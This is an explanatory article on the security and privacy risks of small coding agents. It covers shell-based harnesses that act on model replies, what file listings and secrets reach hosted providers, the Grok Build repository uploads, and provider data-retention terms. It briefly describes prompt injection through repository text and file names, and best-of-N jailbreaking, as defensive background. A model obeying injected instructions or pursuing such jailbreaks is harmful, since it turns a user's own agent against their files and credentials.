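# Security and privacy risks of small coding agents that write files and call hosted model APIs

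## How a small coding agent works and what it is trusted with

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, write files and usually run commands, in a loop, to do a programming task. The best-known ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are large products, but a few dozen lines of shell can send a list of the user's files to a hosted model (one that runs on a provider's servers and is reached over the internet) and then write a file or run a command according to the reply. Such a script runs on the user's computer under the user's account, and the model is paid for through the user's API key. Most of the script's security and privacy risks follow from this arrangement, because it sends private text to a company's servers and changes the user's machine based on what comes back.

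In *Designing agentic loops*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) explains that a language model on its own only writes text, so somebody has to write the program that sends it a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions and sends back the results. This program, called the harness, is ordinary code and also enforces any limits.

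The harness makes every file change, so a limit on the agent exists only where the harness code or the operating system enforces it. An instruction such as "never touch files outside this project" is only more text for the model to read, and it doesn't block a write if the model's next reply doesn't follow it.

### The example agent

Take a shell script of about 40 lines and call it the example agent. The user opens a terminal in a project directory, the workspace, and starts the script with a request such as "add a verbose option to the parser". The script first collects the names and paths of the files it finds there. This is the workspace listing, and the model needs it to find its way around. The script then sends the listing and the request to the provider with `curl`, a standard command-line program for network requests:

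```sh
listing=$(find . -type f | head -n 500)
# The script packs $listing, the request and its fixed
# instructions into $body, as JSON.
reply=$(printf '%s' "$body" | curl -s "$API_URL" \
  -H "x-api-key: $API_KEY" \
  -H "content-type: application/json" -d @-)
```

The `find` command here excludes nothing, so the 500 paths can include hidden files and files that the project's version control ignores. At this stage, the agent sends only the file names. The fixed instructions tell the model to answer in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), with `path` and `content` fields for writing a file and a `command` field for running a command.

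Once the script has pulled the model's answer out of the provider's reply and stored it in `$text`, it acts on it:

```sh
path=$(printf '%s' "$text" | jq -r '.path // empty')
command=$(printf '%s' "$text" | jq -r '.command // empty')

if [ -n "$path" ]; then
  printf '%s' "$text" | jq -r '.content' > "$path"
fi
if [ -n "$command" ] && [ "$ALLOW_COMMANDS" = 1 ]; then
  output=$(sh -c "$command" 2>&1)
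fi
```

`jq` reads fields from JSON. The `>` sign creates the named file, or replaces it if it already exists. The last three lines run a command and capture its output, but only if the user has set `ALLOW_COMMANDS` to 1. If commands are off, the script stops after one write. Otherwise, it adds the model's answer and the command's output to the conversation, sends everything again, and repeats until a reply names neither a file nor a command. The script never checks whether the path is inside the workspace, whether a file of that name already exists, or what the command does.

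This design is ordinary. In *You Could've Invented Claude Code*, Nader builds a similar agent step by step from `bash`, `curl` and `jq`. Nader points out that the agent executes arbitrary commands with no safety checks, then adds some.

A model reply that names a file to write or a command to run is a tool call, a structured request for the harness to act. The example agent uses a home-made format for these calls, while the large providers build one into their interfaces. In Anthropic's version, described in *How tool use works*, the program declares which tools exist and what inputs each one takes. The model's response then contains a block with a tool name and its arguments, the program runs the operation, and the result goes back in the next request. The loop continues as long as each response ends with a tool request. Typed arguments make a harness less fragile than one that parses free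 text, but the harness still runs the tools. In Anthropic's words, the model "never runs anything on its own". The exception is a few tools, including web search and a code sandbox, that Anthropic runs on its own servers if the program enables them, which the example agent does not.

The context is all the text the model receives in one request: the instructions, the listing, any file contents, the earlier turns and the output of commands. It grows as the agent works, and many harnesses send all of it every time. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's command-line agent resends the conversation with each request rather than relying on a copy stored at the provider, partly to suit customers for whom OpenAI stores no data. The example agent works the same way. If each step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments in which models measure text), then *n* steps transmit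 about *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. Twenty steps that each add 2,000 tokens produce 40,000 tokens of new text but transmit about 420,000. If a command prints a password in step two, the harness therefore sends it to the provider in every later step unless it shortens the history first.

### Small agents in use

Several published tools come close to the example agent in size and differ a good deal in their limits.

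The nearest is pu.sh, about 400 lines of shell that need only `sh`, `curl` and the text-processing program `awk`. Its author, who publishes on GitHub as NahimNasser, announced it on the forum Hacker News in *Show HN: Pu.sh*. It gives the model seven tools: one to run shell commands, and others to read, write, edit, search, find and list files. The author says that the loop is tiny and that nearly everything else in a "real" agent is convenience and hardening. In the same post, the author admits that other coding agents wrote the `awk` code and says, "I cannot read most of this code." Several forum readers objected that squeezing the source into few lines had made it hard to read, and one called it a security nightmare. A more readable version followed. In principle a user can check a short harness in an afternoon, which is a real advantage over a large product, but a low line count does not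 guarantee that the code is readable enough to check.

NahimNasser credits pi, an open-source TypeScript agent, as the model for pu.sh. *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, by pi's creator, Zechner (2025), describes four default tools: read, write, edit and `bash`, which runs any shell command. Users who want to rule out changes can choose tools that only read and search. Pi has no permission checks. Zechner left them out because he thinks they add little once an agent can both write and run code. The project's current guidance, *Run Pi safely*, states that pi can read, change or run anything the user's account can, and that it makes many tool calls without asking the user.

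Willison's own small agent, described in *llm-coding-agent 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026), is more cautious. It has six tools, again including one that runs shell commands, but it asks the user for approval by default. The `--allow` option skips approval for commands that match a pattern such as `pytest*`, and `--yolo` turns approval off entirely. The file listing is also narrower than the example agent's. It returns at most 200 paths and skips hidden directories, the folders where JavaScript and Python keep installed packages and compiled files, and, inside a git repository, anything git is set to ignore. Willison calls the release a "slop-alpha" because a language model wrote the specification and the code from two prompts.

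According to the README of robitec97's *scay*, a small agent written in Go, the agent by default reads, lists and searches without asking, but asks the user before writing, editing or running commands. This protects the machine against changes but doesn't prevent disclosure, because whatever the agent reads becomes part of the context and goes to the model's provider (unless the user runs a model locally, which scay also supports).

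These are four tools out of many, and users would have to read a tool's documentation or source to know which default applies. The defaults also depend on the harness working as its author intended, which is hard to achieve even with some care. Joshi listed 30 decisions that a harness has to get right, from how a turn ends to how it hides login files, and checked them against a desktop harness Joshi had built. Of the 30, 11 held, 14 did not, and 5 were not tested. Because this was one harness, rated only by its builder, the proportions are weak evidence about pi or pu.sh, but they are still a reason not to treat a feature list as a test result.

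### Writing files and running commands

An operating system normally decides what a process may do based on the account that started it. The example agent runs under the user's account, so it can open every file the user can open, whatever the task. Security researchers call permissions granted this way ambient authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives a test for it in coding agents, which is whether naming a resource is enough to act on it. The example agent's script writes to the path in the model's reply, whether that is the parser or a file in a different project, with the same permissions and no extra step.

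This runs against a 1975 principle from the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, that every program should operate with the fewest privileges its job requires and start with no access at all. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which quotes them, argues that coding agents routinely invert that default because they inherit the user's access to files, credentials and the network and then take in text from unvetted sources. Bouras and colleagues describe the same problem as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Here, the harness has the user's privileges and uses them on whatever names the model picks.

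How much this matters depends heavily on whether the agent can run commands. With commands off, the example agent can send a listing and a request to one network address, and it can create or replace one file per run anywhere the user has permission to write. The script doesn't send file contents, so they reach the model only if the user pastes them into the request. The script also can't delete a file, though overwriting one with the wrong text may be just as bad. Someone could confirm these limits by reading the code, but the agent can still cause harm within them. The path might point outside the workspace, and a file the agent writes may run later, when the user starts the tests or another program loads it.

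When commands are enabled, no such inventory is possible. The line `sh -c "$command"` starts a new shell under the user's account, and the operating system has no record that a model chose the command. The shell can start any program the user could start, and each of those programs can use the user's files and network connection. Bouras and colleagues sort the effects of tools into reading, writing and executing, and consider executing the broadest, since an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's git history or install packages. Willison likewise writes that a rogue agent with a shell can do anything you could do by running a command yourself. The account's permissions still limit the command, so it does not gain administrator rights that the user lacks and cannot open another user's protected files.

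Commands also remove the limit on what can enter the model's context. The script sends a command's output to the provider in the next request, so the context can include any file that a command can print.

According to Pi's guidance, the working folder sets the default location for tools but does not prevent commands from reaching other paths. The same is true of the example agent, whose workspace is just the directory in which each command starts. Permitting only a few trusted programs also restricts an agent less than one might expect. Bouras and colleagues give the example of `pytest`, a common program for running Python tests, which loads the project's own code when it starts. An agent that may edit that code and run `pytest` can in effect run any Python it writes.

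The three lines that run a command give the example agent most of its power over the machine. They also make it useful, because it needs them to run the tests, read the error and try again.

### What can go wrong, and where

A threat model is a list of what is worth protecting, who or what might harm it, and where the harm could get in. For a small coding agent the things worth protecting are:

- the source code, which may be confidential;
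- credentials, meaning passwords, keys and access tokens, including those that have nothing to do with the task;
- the user's files, in the workspace and elsewhere;
- the account with the model's provider, on which anyone holding the key can run up charges.

Willison adds the machine itself, which an attacker could use as a relay for attacks on other targets.

Mistakes can cause harm even without an attacker. The model may name the wrong file, or the harness may mishandle a reply. For example, Joshi lists a fault in which the harness carries out half of a tool call because the connection dropped.

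Harm can also come from hostile content. Bouras and colleagues treat the user's request, the system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted, and everything from the repository or a command's output as untrusted. The model receives both together as text. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows an instruction from an untrusted source as if it came from the user.

The remaining sources of harm are the companies and people the user relies on. The provider receives every request, decides how long to keep it, and produces the reply that the script carries out. The maker of the tool has, if anything, more direct power, because the harness runs with the user's permissions before any model is involved. One of the installation methods in scay's README downloads a script and runs it immediately. This is a common way to distribute small tools, but it requires a good deal of trust in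 the publisher. Extensions to a harness require the same trust, since pi runs them with its own permissions.

In the example agent, data crosses from one level of trust to another at five points.

| Point in the loop | What crosses | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Script to provider | The listing, the request and, with commands on, whatever commands have printed | Private text leaves the machine |
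| Provider to script | A path, file content, a command | Text that nobody has reviewed decides what the script does |
| Script to disk | The new file | Other programs may later read it or run it |
| Command to machine and network | Anything the user's account can reach | The effects are no longer confined to one file |
| Files and output to context | Names, code, comments, error messages | Other people may have written them |

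The agent's first request includes file names. In a shared repository, other contributors chose many of these names, so untrusted text reaches the model before the agent opens any file. Bouras and colleagues' design also starts by giving a model the names of the project's files, but they did not evaluate attacks through file names.

Joshi's model of a full-size harness also includes crossings for extensions, text from other agents, and work that starts when nobody is present. The example agent has none of these as written, but a user can add the last one with a single line of configuration that runs the agent on a schedule.

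Pi's maker may not regard any of this as a defect. Its guidance generally places expected agent behaviour, prompt injection from untrusted content and the lack of a built-in sandbox (limits that the operating system enforces on what a process can reach) outside the tool's security boundary. An issue counts as a vulnerability only if the report demonstrates a bypass of a privilege boundary, or access that the local user did not already have. By that standard, an agent command that deletes the user's home directory is not a vulnerability, since the user could have run the same command.

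## What leaves the machine: file listings, file contents and hidden uploads

A coding agent can send data off the user's machine in three ways. The harness sends the workspace listing, and it sends file contents, usually because the model requested them. The tool may also upload other data, such as usage statistics or a copy of the project, whether or not the model needs it. The example agent has no uploads of this third kind. Its only network call is the `curl` line, although a command it runs can open its own connections. In a large product, the user can't tell from the on-screen conversation what else the program is sending.

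### The file listing

File names can be confidential even if nobody opens the files. Here are five lines from an invented listing:

```text
./clients/northgate-bank/merger-model.xlsx
./docs/launch-plan-smartwatch.md
./hr/redundancies-october.csv
./deploy/keys/production-signing.pem
./.git/refs/heads/fix-unreported-breach
```

These reveal a client's name and the kind of deal it is planning, an unreleased product, a round of layoffs, and where the company keeps a signing key. The last line is a branch name. It appears because Git can store a branch as a file inside its hidden `.git` directory, and the example agent's `find` command lists hidden files too.

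The path to a key file is much less sensitive than the key itself, but the model can use it to print the file if commands are enabled. Anyone who later obtains a copy of the request also learns where to look for the key.

The paths that the script sends depend heavily on the directory in which the user starts the agent. In a home directory, the 500 paths could come from anywhere below it, including tax records, photographs and the folder that holds SSH keys (files used to log in to other computers). The `find` command doesn't sort its results, so the user can't easily predict which 500 will be sent. Replacing it with `git ls-files`, which lists only the files that git tracks, leaves out git's internal files and anything nobody has committed or staged. If a tracked folder is named after a client, that name will still appear in the list. A separate problem is that file names can contain instructions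 to the model.

### File contents and the resent history

With commands on, the history that the example agent resends soon outweighs the new text. Suppose the listing is 3 KB, or about 60 paths of 50 characters, and that the agent reads one 8 KB file after each reply. The first request is then 3 KB, the second 11 KB, the third 19 KB and the tenth 75 KB. Leaving aside the fixed instructions and the model's own replies, *n* requests send

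3*n* + 8 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 KB.

For ten requests, this comes to 30 + 360 = 390 KB, of which only 75 KB is distinct text. A secret in the file that the agent read after the first reply appears in nine of the ten requests. After twenty requests, the total is 1,580 KB, of which 155 KB is distinct, and the agent has sent the secret nineteen times.

Sending a password to the same provider repeatedly creates further problems, although sending it nine times is not nine times as bad as sending it once. If the user notices the password after the third request and deletes it from the file, the harness keeps sending the copy in its history. If the harness lets the user switch to another provider's model mid-session, the new provider receives everything the agent has read so far. If a company gateway logs requests, the password may also have to be removed from nine records rather than one.

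Some providers can store the conversation on their own servers, so the program sends only what is new and a reference to the rest. The ten requests would then total about 75 KB, and the secret would cross the network once. The provider has to keep a copy between requests because it still gives the model the full conversation every time. The user also loses some control, because the harness can no longer cut a secret out of the history before the next request. The user has to delete the stored conversation at the provider or abandon it for a new one. The next section covers how long providers keep these copies.

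### Ignore rules

Many projects have a `.gitignore` file, which lists files that git should leave out of version control, and many agents use the same rules to decide which files to list. It is easy to conclude that ignored files stay private. Two commands show why they may not:

```sh
git ls-files --cached --others --exclude-standard
grep -rn "DATABASE_URL" .
```

The first lists the project's tracked files and any new files that git is not ignoring. If the project ignores its `.env` file (a plain-text settings file that often contains passwords and keys), the list omits it. The second searches every file below the current directory, including those git ignores. If `.env` defines `DATABASE_URL`, the search prints that line, including the password, and the example agent sends it to the provider in the next request.

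The model may read the secrets in a `.env` file while only looking for where the program gets its database address. A line of code that loads the file, or the `.env.example` template that many projects include, can also reveal that the file exists. Some search programs, such as `ripgrep`, skip ignored and hidden files by default, but a command can turn that off or use a different program.

A harness could block its own file-reading tool from opening ignored files. This is worth doing because it prevents the model from accidentally reading `.env` with that tool, but a model with shell access can still read the file by running a command.

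Most of the trouble comes from `.env` files, Git history and untracked files. The `.env` file is usually ignored, but it has to be on disk because the program under development needs it, and a failing test may print a connection string that includes the password. Git history keeps a secret after someone deletes it from the current version, so an agent that runs `git log -p` to find when a bug appeared could print it. Untracked files are often temporary, such as a database export, and no ignore rule covers them unless someone wrote one. Git applies its ignore rules only to untracked files, so adding `.env` to `.gitignore` after committing it changes nothing until someone removes it from tracking. Even then, the old commits still contain it.

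| Data | In a listing made by the first command above | Within reach of a shell command | In a full copy of the git repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked `.env` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignored `.env`, never committed | No | Yes | No |
| New file, neither ignored nor committed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Secret deleted in a later commit | No | Yes, through git | Yes |

The last column matters when a tool uploads the repository itself.

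### The Grok Build upload

Grok Build is the command-line coding agent from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and also goes by SpaceXAI. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (July 2026), the pseudonymous researcher cereblab published recordings of what version 0.2.93 sent from a Mac under an ordinary consumer login.

Encryption normally hides the contents of such traffic, even from the machine's owner. To read it, cereblab routed Grok Build's traffic through mitmproxy, a program that passes traffic between an application and the internet, and set the Mac to trust the certificates mitmproxy issues. The proxy decrypted each request, logged its address, size and response status, and saved the bodies of requests to xAI. The test files held fake secrets with unique markers, so a marker in a saved request identified the file it came from.

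In the recordings, requests to the model contained the files the agent had read, including a `.env` file whose fake API key and database password were sent unaltered. Grok Build also sent the same values through a second channel, a session archive that it uploaded for storage.

With a 12 GB repository of random files that the agent never opened, the storage channel received 5.10 GiB before cereblab stopped recording, while five model requests totaled about 192 KB. Uploads continued after the account reached its usage limit and the provider began refusing model requests.

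This is a ratio of about 27,800 to 1, and several press reports repeated that figure or one close to it. But the ratio depends heavily on the size of the test repository, which cereblab had filled with data that would not compress. A smaller test gives better evidence of what the uploads contained. In a real project of 47 files, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files. Grok Build uploaded a roughly 152 KB git bundle (a single file containing a repository's contents and history). In it, cereblab found all four of the project's commits and a planted file, marker intact, that the agent had no permission to open. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

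The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) argues, contrary to some accounts, that the recording does not show the model disobeying its user, and that seems right. In an earlier control run with a similar prompt, none of the requests to the model contained the marker from the unread file. The bundle went through separate upload code, which a prompt could not switch off. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting made no difference either.

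cereblab was careful about the limits of the evidence. The recordings show that the data left the machine and that the server accepted it, and they do not show that xAI trained on it. The 12 GB upload was still running when the recording ended, so nobody knows whether it would have finished. The fake secrets did not have the format of real keys, so a filter for real ones may have existed. cereblab had also looked for a description of the uploads only in the installation script and the quickstart material, not in all of xAI's documentation.

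It is also unclear whether the tool uploaded files that had never been committed. According to The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the forum, ignored files that were never committed stayed out of the bundle. That follows from how git builds a bundle, but cereblab did not test ignored files, and the bundle may not have been the only route. A commenter on cereblab's write-up who had the same version found 339 queued uploads of project archives in a local log, including some from a session started in the user's home directory. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes another user who ran the tool in a home directory and reported seeing it upload SSH keys and a password manager's database. These reports are weaker evidence than a saved request, but anyone who ran the tool in a home directory would be unwise to assume that it uploaded only tracked files.

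On 13 July the uploads stopped without a new version of the program. cereblab ran the same version six more times and saw no storage uploads, and the settings sent by xAI's server now disabled them. xAI said on X that it never kept code from customers with zero data retention (under which the provider does not store prompts and replies), and it pointed other users to a `/privacy` command. cereblab tested the command and found that it controlled retention but did not stop the program from sending data. Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. xAI later said that it had turned retention off by default from 12 July, and it published the source code on 15 July.

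Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* lists as unknown how many users were affected, which versions were involved, how long the data was stored and whether anyone looked at it. No independent audit had confirmed the deletion when TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* appeared. TNW also reports that xAI had marketed the tool as transmitting nothing from the codebase during a session, which is impossible for any agent whose hosted model has to read the code.

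The upload code remained after uploads were switched off in July. The Hacker News cites an analysis that found it still present in version 0.2.99, where the server setting kept it from running. In the published source, Willison found remnants of it that seemed to be disabled, including an upload function that only returned an error. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026), an unofficial changelog from September, mentions "turn-end trace uploads" again but doesn't describe their contents. This does not prove that the repository uploads had returned, but it is not safe to assume that uploads are disabled in every version after July.

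Other large agents do not appear to have behaved this way. According to The Hacker News, cereblab's comparison found no repository bundle from Claude Code or Codex. Google's Gemini CLI sent none while idle, but its test on a realistic task hit a usage limit before it finished. In October, The Stochastic Parrot ran the three tools three times each and found neither planted markers nor signs of a git bundle. The site is machine-run and used one prompt on one computer, so its nine runs are useful but limited evidence. In those runs, Codex did upload about 400 KB of usage metrics, which contained no file contents.

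Some products also send code so they can build a search index. Gergely's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* says that the code editor Cursor computes its index on the user's machine and sends only embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text. But when Cursor's Privacy Mode is off, it may store and train on codebase data, according to Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*.

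### Sending less

The most direct remedy for a small agent is to stop sending a general listing and have the user name the files. The example agent could take file names as arguments, such as `parser.py` and `tests/test_parser.py`, and send only those names and the files' contents. With commands off, this is a firm limit because the script has no other way to read a file, though it should resolve symbolic links first, since a listed name can point to a file elsewhere. With commands on, the list only determines what the model receives at the start. Naming files is also less convenient because the user has to know which ones matter. A named file can still contain a password.

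Redaction means replacing secrets before the harness sends them. A simple version reads the values in `.env` and replaces them wherever they appear in a request. A broader version also looks for patterns, such as the fixed prefixes many services put on their keys. The filter has to cover everything that enters the conversation, including command output and error messages. It should run before the text joins the history, because otherwise an unfiltered copy stays there for later requests.

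Exact matching misses a password that a program has encoded or split across two lines, and pattern matching misses one that looks like an ordinary word. Neither method detects a client's name or an unannounced product unless somebody has listed it. Redaction can also damage files. If the example agent reads a configuration file in which the filter has replaced the password with `[REDACTED]`, and the model returns the whole file with one setting added, the agent will write the placeholder over the real password. A harness that redacts what it reads should block any write that contains its placeholder.

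A clean working copy avoids some of this by keeping private material out of the directory. For a project in git, two commands are enough:

```sh
mkdir ../agent-copy
git archive HEAD | tar -x -C ../agent-copy
```

The copy holds the tracked files as of the last commit, without ignored files, untracked files or history. A shallow clone also leaves out the old commits, but it records the original repository's location, so a later git command can fetch the rest. If the tests need a `.env` file, the user can write one with made-up values. Unlike a filter in the harness, a clean copy would probably also have limited what Grok Build's uploader could take, since in cereblab's tests the tool uploaded the repository it ran in.

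A separate Git checkout still contains any tracked secrets, and it lacks uncommitted work. The original project also remains on the same disk under the same account, so a shell command can read it by its path unless the operating system blocks access.

Users can also inspect what their own agent sends. In the example agent, one extra line can save `$body` to a file before `curl` runs. That file will contain every secret the agent has sent, so it is safer to keep it outside the workspace and delete it afterwards. For a product with many thousands of lines of code, using a proxy and planted markers, as in cereblab's test, is more practical than reading the source.

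A test that finds no leak can still have missed one. cereblab first measured the network use of the Grok Build process, saw less than 1 MB and wrongly concluded that the large uploads were failing. A separate process was doing the uploading, and some of the data went straight to Google's servers rather than to xAI's. Searching the saved request for the marker would normally have found nothing either, because Git compresses the files in a bundle, so cereblab had to clone the bundle to recover the marker. A proxy that only records traffic reveals a leak after the data has left the machine. If a test turns up real credentials, the user needs to replace them, including any that survive only in git history.

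Settings that turn off uploads also need testing. The commenter who found the queued uploads initially reported that Grok Build ignored two of its privacy settings, but withdrew the claim because environment variables left over in the test shell had been overriding the settings file. In the corrected tests, the local setting `disable_codebase_upload` blocked the repository upload even when other settings were set to force it on.

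Even a careful test applies only to the version and server settings at the time. The same Grok Build program uploaded repositories one day and stopped the next because xAI had changed a setting remotely, and a company could make the opposite change just as quietly. Anthropic has added a variable to Claude Code, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, that stops the program from fetching such settings. Each setting then takes its built-in default, and telemetry stays on unless the user turns it off separately.

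## What the provider keeps, and for how long

Once a request reaches the provider, the user can't take it back or see who reads it, and has to rely on the provider's terms. Those terms deal with four things that are easy to confuse:

- abuse monitoring, where the provider keeps prompts and replies for a time so that it can look for fraud, malware and other prohibited uses;
- application state, which a feature of the API stores because it needs the data to work, such as a conversation that the program doesn't want to resend;
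- training, where the provider uses the text to improve later models;
- access, meaning that employees, contractors or a court can read what the provider has stored.

The first two are forms of retention, which means storing requests and replies after the provider has delivered the reply. A promise about one of the four doesn't cover the other three. A company can truthfully say that it doesn't train on customers' code and still keep that code for a month, and a court can demand logs that the company's staff aren't allowed to read.

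### API keys

As of late November 2026, OpenAI says in its API documentation that since March 2023 it has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. It still keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

Application state depends on the endpoint, the particular API address that a program calls. OpenAI's Chat Completions endpoint normally stores none. The Responses endpoint stores each response for at least 30 days unless the program tells it not to, and the Conversations endpoint keeps data until the customer deletes it. Two scripts that send the same file to the same model can therefore leave different copies behind. If the example agent used the Responses endpoint, one extra field in its request would prevent the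 stored response:

```json
"store": false
```

This has no effect on the abuse log, which would still hold the request for up to 30 days.

Zero data retention keeps the customer's content out of the abuse logs and makes OpenAI treat `store` as false, even if the program sets it to true. Customers have to apply through the sales team and meet additional requirements, so a developer with a personal account should plan on the default terms. Approved customers still have to check which features the agent uses, because uploaded files and stored conversations are not eligible and OpenAI may keep them. Prompt caching, which avoids processing the same text twice, can leave encrypted intermediate data on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. If the agent calls a tool on another company's server, that company's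 policy applies to the data it receives.

Under its ordinary API terms, Anthropic does not train on customers' content, keeps it for 30 days by default, and offers zero data retention to customers who apply for it, according to *Who Reads Your Prompts*, a Mesh Intelligence newsletter article that compares providers as of April 2026. If its systems flag content, Anthropic keeps it for two years.

Google's data terms for the Gemini API depend on whether the user pays. Under the 2025 terms, Google could use prompts and replies from the unpaid service to improve its products, human reviewers could read them, and Google told users not to submit confidential information. Google did not use prompts from the paid service to improve its products, but logged them for a limited period to detect abuse. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK got the paid service's data terms even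 if they paid nothing. Someone who tests a small agent on a free key may therefore not get a paying customer's privacy terms, though Google may have revised the terms since.

### The same agent under different terms

A subscription to a chat product usually comes with weaker privacy terms than an API key from the same company, even if it costs more. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it trains on new and resumed chats unless the user opts out. Mesh Intelligence reports that Anthropic keeps these chats for five years if the "Help improve Claude" setting is on, and for 30 days if it is off. The consumer terms also apply to Claude Code when the user signs in with a Pro or Max subscription. If the user runs Claude Code with an API key, the commercial terms apply.

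OpenAI also treats API customers and consumers differently. Its *US privacy policy* doesn't cover content it processes for API customers, which falls under their own agreements. For ChatGPT, the setting that allows training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for business accounts, according to Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*. The article, citing 404 Media, also reports that outside contractors grade some consumer conversations. A filter first removes personal details, though OpenAI admits that it can miss some. Turning off the training setting affects only new conversations. The report is about chats and doesn't show that contractors read Codex sessions, but it is a reason to check the setting before using a coding agent with a consumer login.

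Who holds the data can also depend on the cloud service used to reach Claude. Claude Code can connect through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, and setting one environment variable can be enough to switch it to one of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, with Bedrock, any retained data stays in Amazon's cloud. With Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, Anthropic holds the data, as it does for its own API. A developer who knows only that their employer uses "Claude on AWS" therefore can't tell whether Amazon or Anthropic has the prompts.

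A routing service such as OpenRouter is another company between the user and the model provider. It accepts requests in one format and forwards them to the provider of the chosen model, so it has to decrypt each one. The user then depends on both the router's terms and the provider's. OpenRouter does not store prompts by default, and users can restrict it to providers with zero retention, but according to its terms, as quoted by Mesh Intelligence, it disclaims responsibility for how those providers handle the data. Switching the example agent to a router takes only a new value for `API_URL`, plus a suitable key and model name. If the author of a small tool has made a router the default, the tool sends everything through that router, and the user may never have read its terms.

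Any company can host a model with published weights, and the host sets the data retention terms, rather than the laboratory that trained the model. For example, a prompt sent to a DeepSeek model on an American company's servers does not go to DeepSeek.

### The 2026 dispute over zero retention

Until June 2026, companies with a zero-data-retention agreement with Anthropic could apply it to any generally available Claude model. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5, which is open to most customers, and Mythos 5, which is available only to approved partners. The requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted, and applied on every cloud platform.

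By late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under the rule, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on 9 November. It gives a minimum retention period of 30 days, after which Anthropic automatically deletes the text unless a safety investigation or legal duty requires keeping it longer. Other Claude models stay under the customer's existing settings. On Anthropic's own platform, retention is set for each workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account), so a company that wants Fable for one project and zero retention for another needs separate workspaces.

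This made no difference to most people running a small agent, because providers already retained data sent through ordinary API keys and subscriptions. It mattered to banks, hospitals, law firms and the software companies that serve them, many of which had promised their clients that no outside company would store the data.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through. Each looks like an isolated oddity, and a system that deletes every request as soon as it has answered can't count them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, adds that some misuse involves credentials stolen from its business customers. This matters to anyone who keeps an API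 key in a script, because a thief's requests may look normal one at a time.

Anthropic also said that, by default, none of its staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access. These controls reduce the risk of casual snooping, but an intruder could still steal the retained copy, or a court could order the company to hand it over.

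OpenAI responded on 19 August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a preview of a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests, but the content stays on storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the checks find something, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected activity but not the text. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more, for instance to appeal a suspension. The exception for flagged images remains.

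In a risk report that month, Anthropic had predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. In the same passage, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic still called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

Both companies have since changed their policies. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let business customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. It offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable until the system was ready, and an early version became available on 23 November. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) reports that customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but they hold the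 encryption keys. The cloud company occasionally runs Anthropic's software for 15 minutes to scan the stored data. If the software finds a problem, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot open the related text.

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. It has also started a closed test of Private Inference, which processes requests inside isolated hardware, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. Private Inference is meant to hide prompts from OpenAI even while the model processes them, which no retention policy can do.

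The two approaches are now closer than the argument in August suggested. OpenAI's current terms require customers who combine zero retention with Private Safety Processing to set up their own storage, so these customers also end up with a copy. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. In one version, it keeps their content in encrypted logs that staff review only if the law requires it. In another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep flagged content and have people read it.

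Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says the disagreement is about how much raw text a provider needs in addition to the warning signals. He points out that no system can detect behavior over time unless it keeps some record. That seems right, so "zero retention" with monitoring across sessions can only mean that the provider itself holds no readable copy. In *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, Popular AI (2026) raises the privacy objection that moving a compulsory copy to the customer's cloud does not get rid of it.

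The safety argument is plausible, but neither company says in its announcement how many attacks it caught only because it had stored earlier requests, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is the right period. If the customer holds the storage instead, the provider's staff can't read the text and thieves can't steal it from the provider's logs. But each customer then has to protect a month of its developers' prompts, including any passwords their agents read.

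### A court order as a test of deletion

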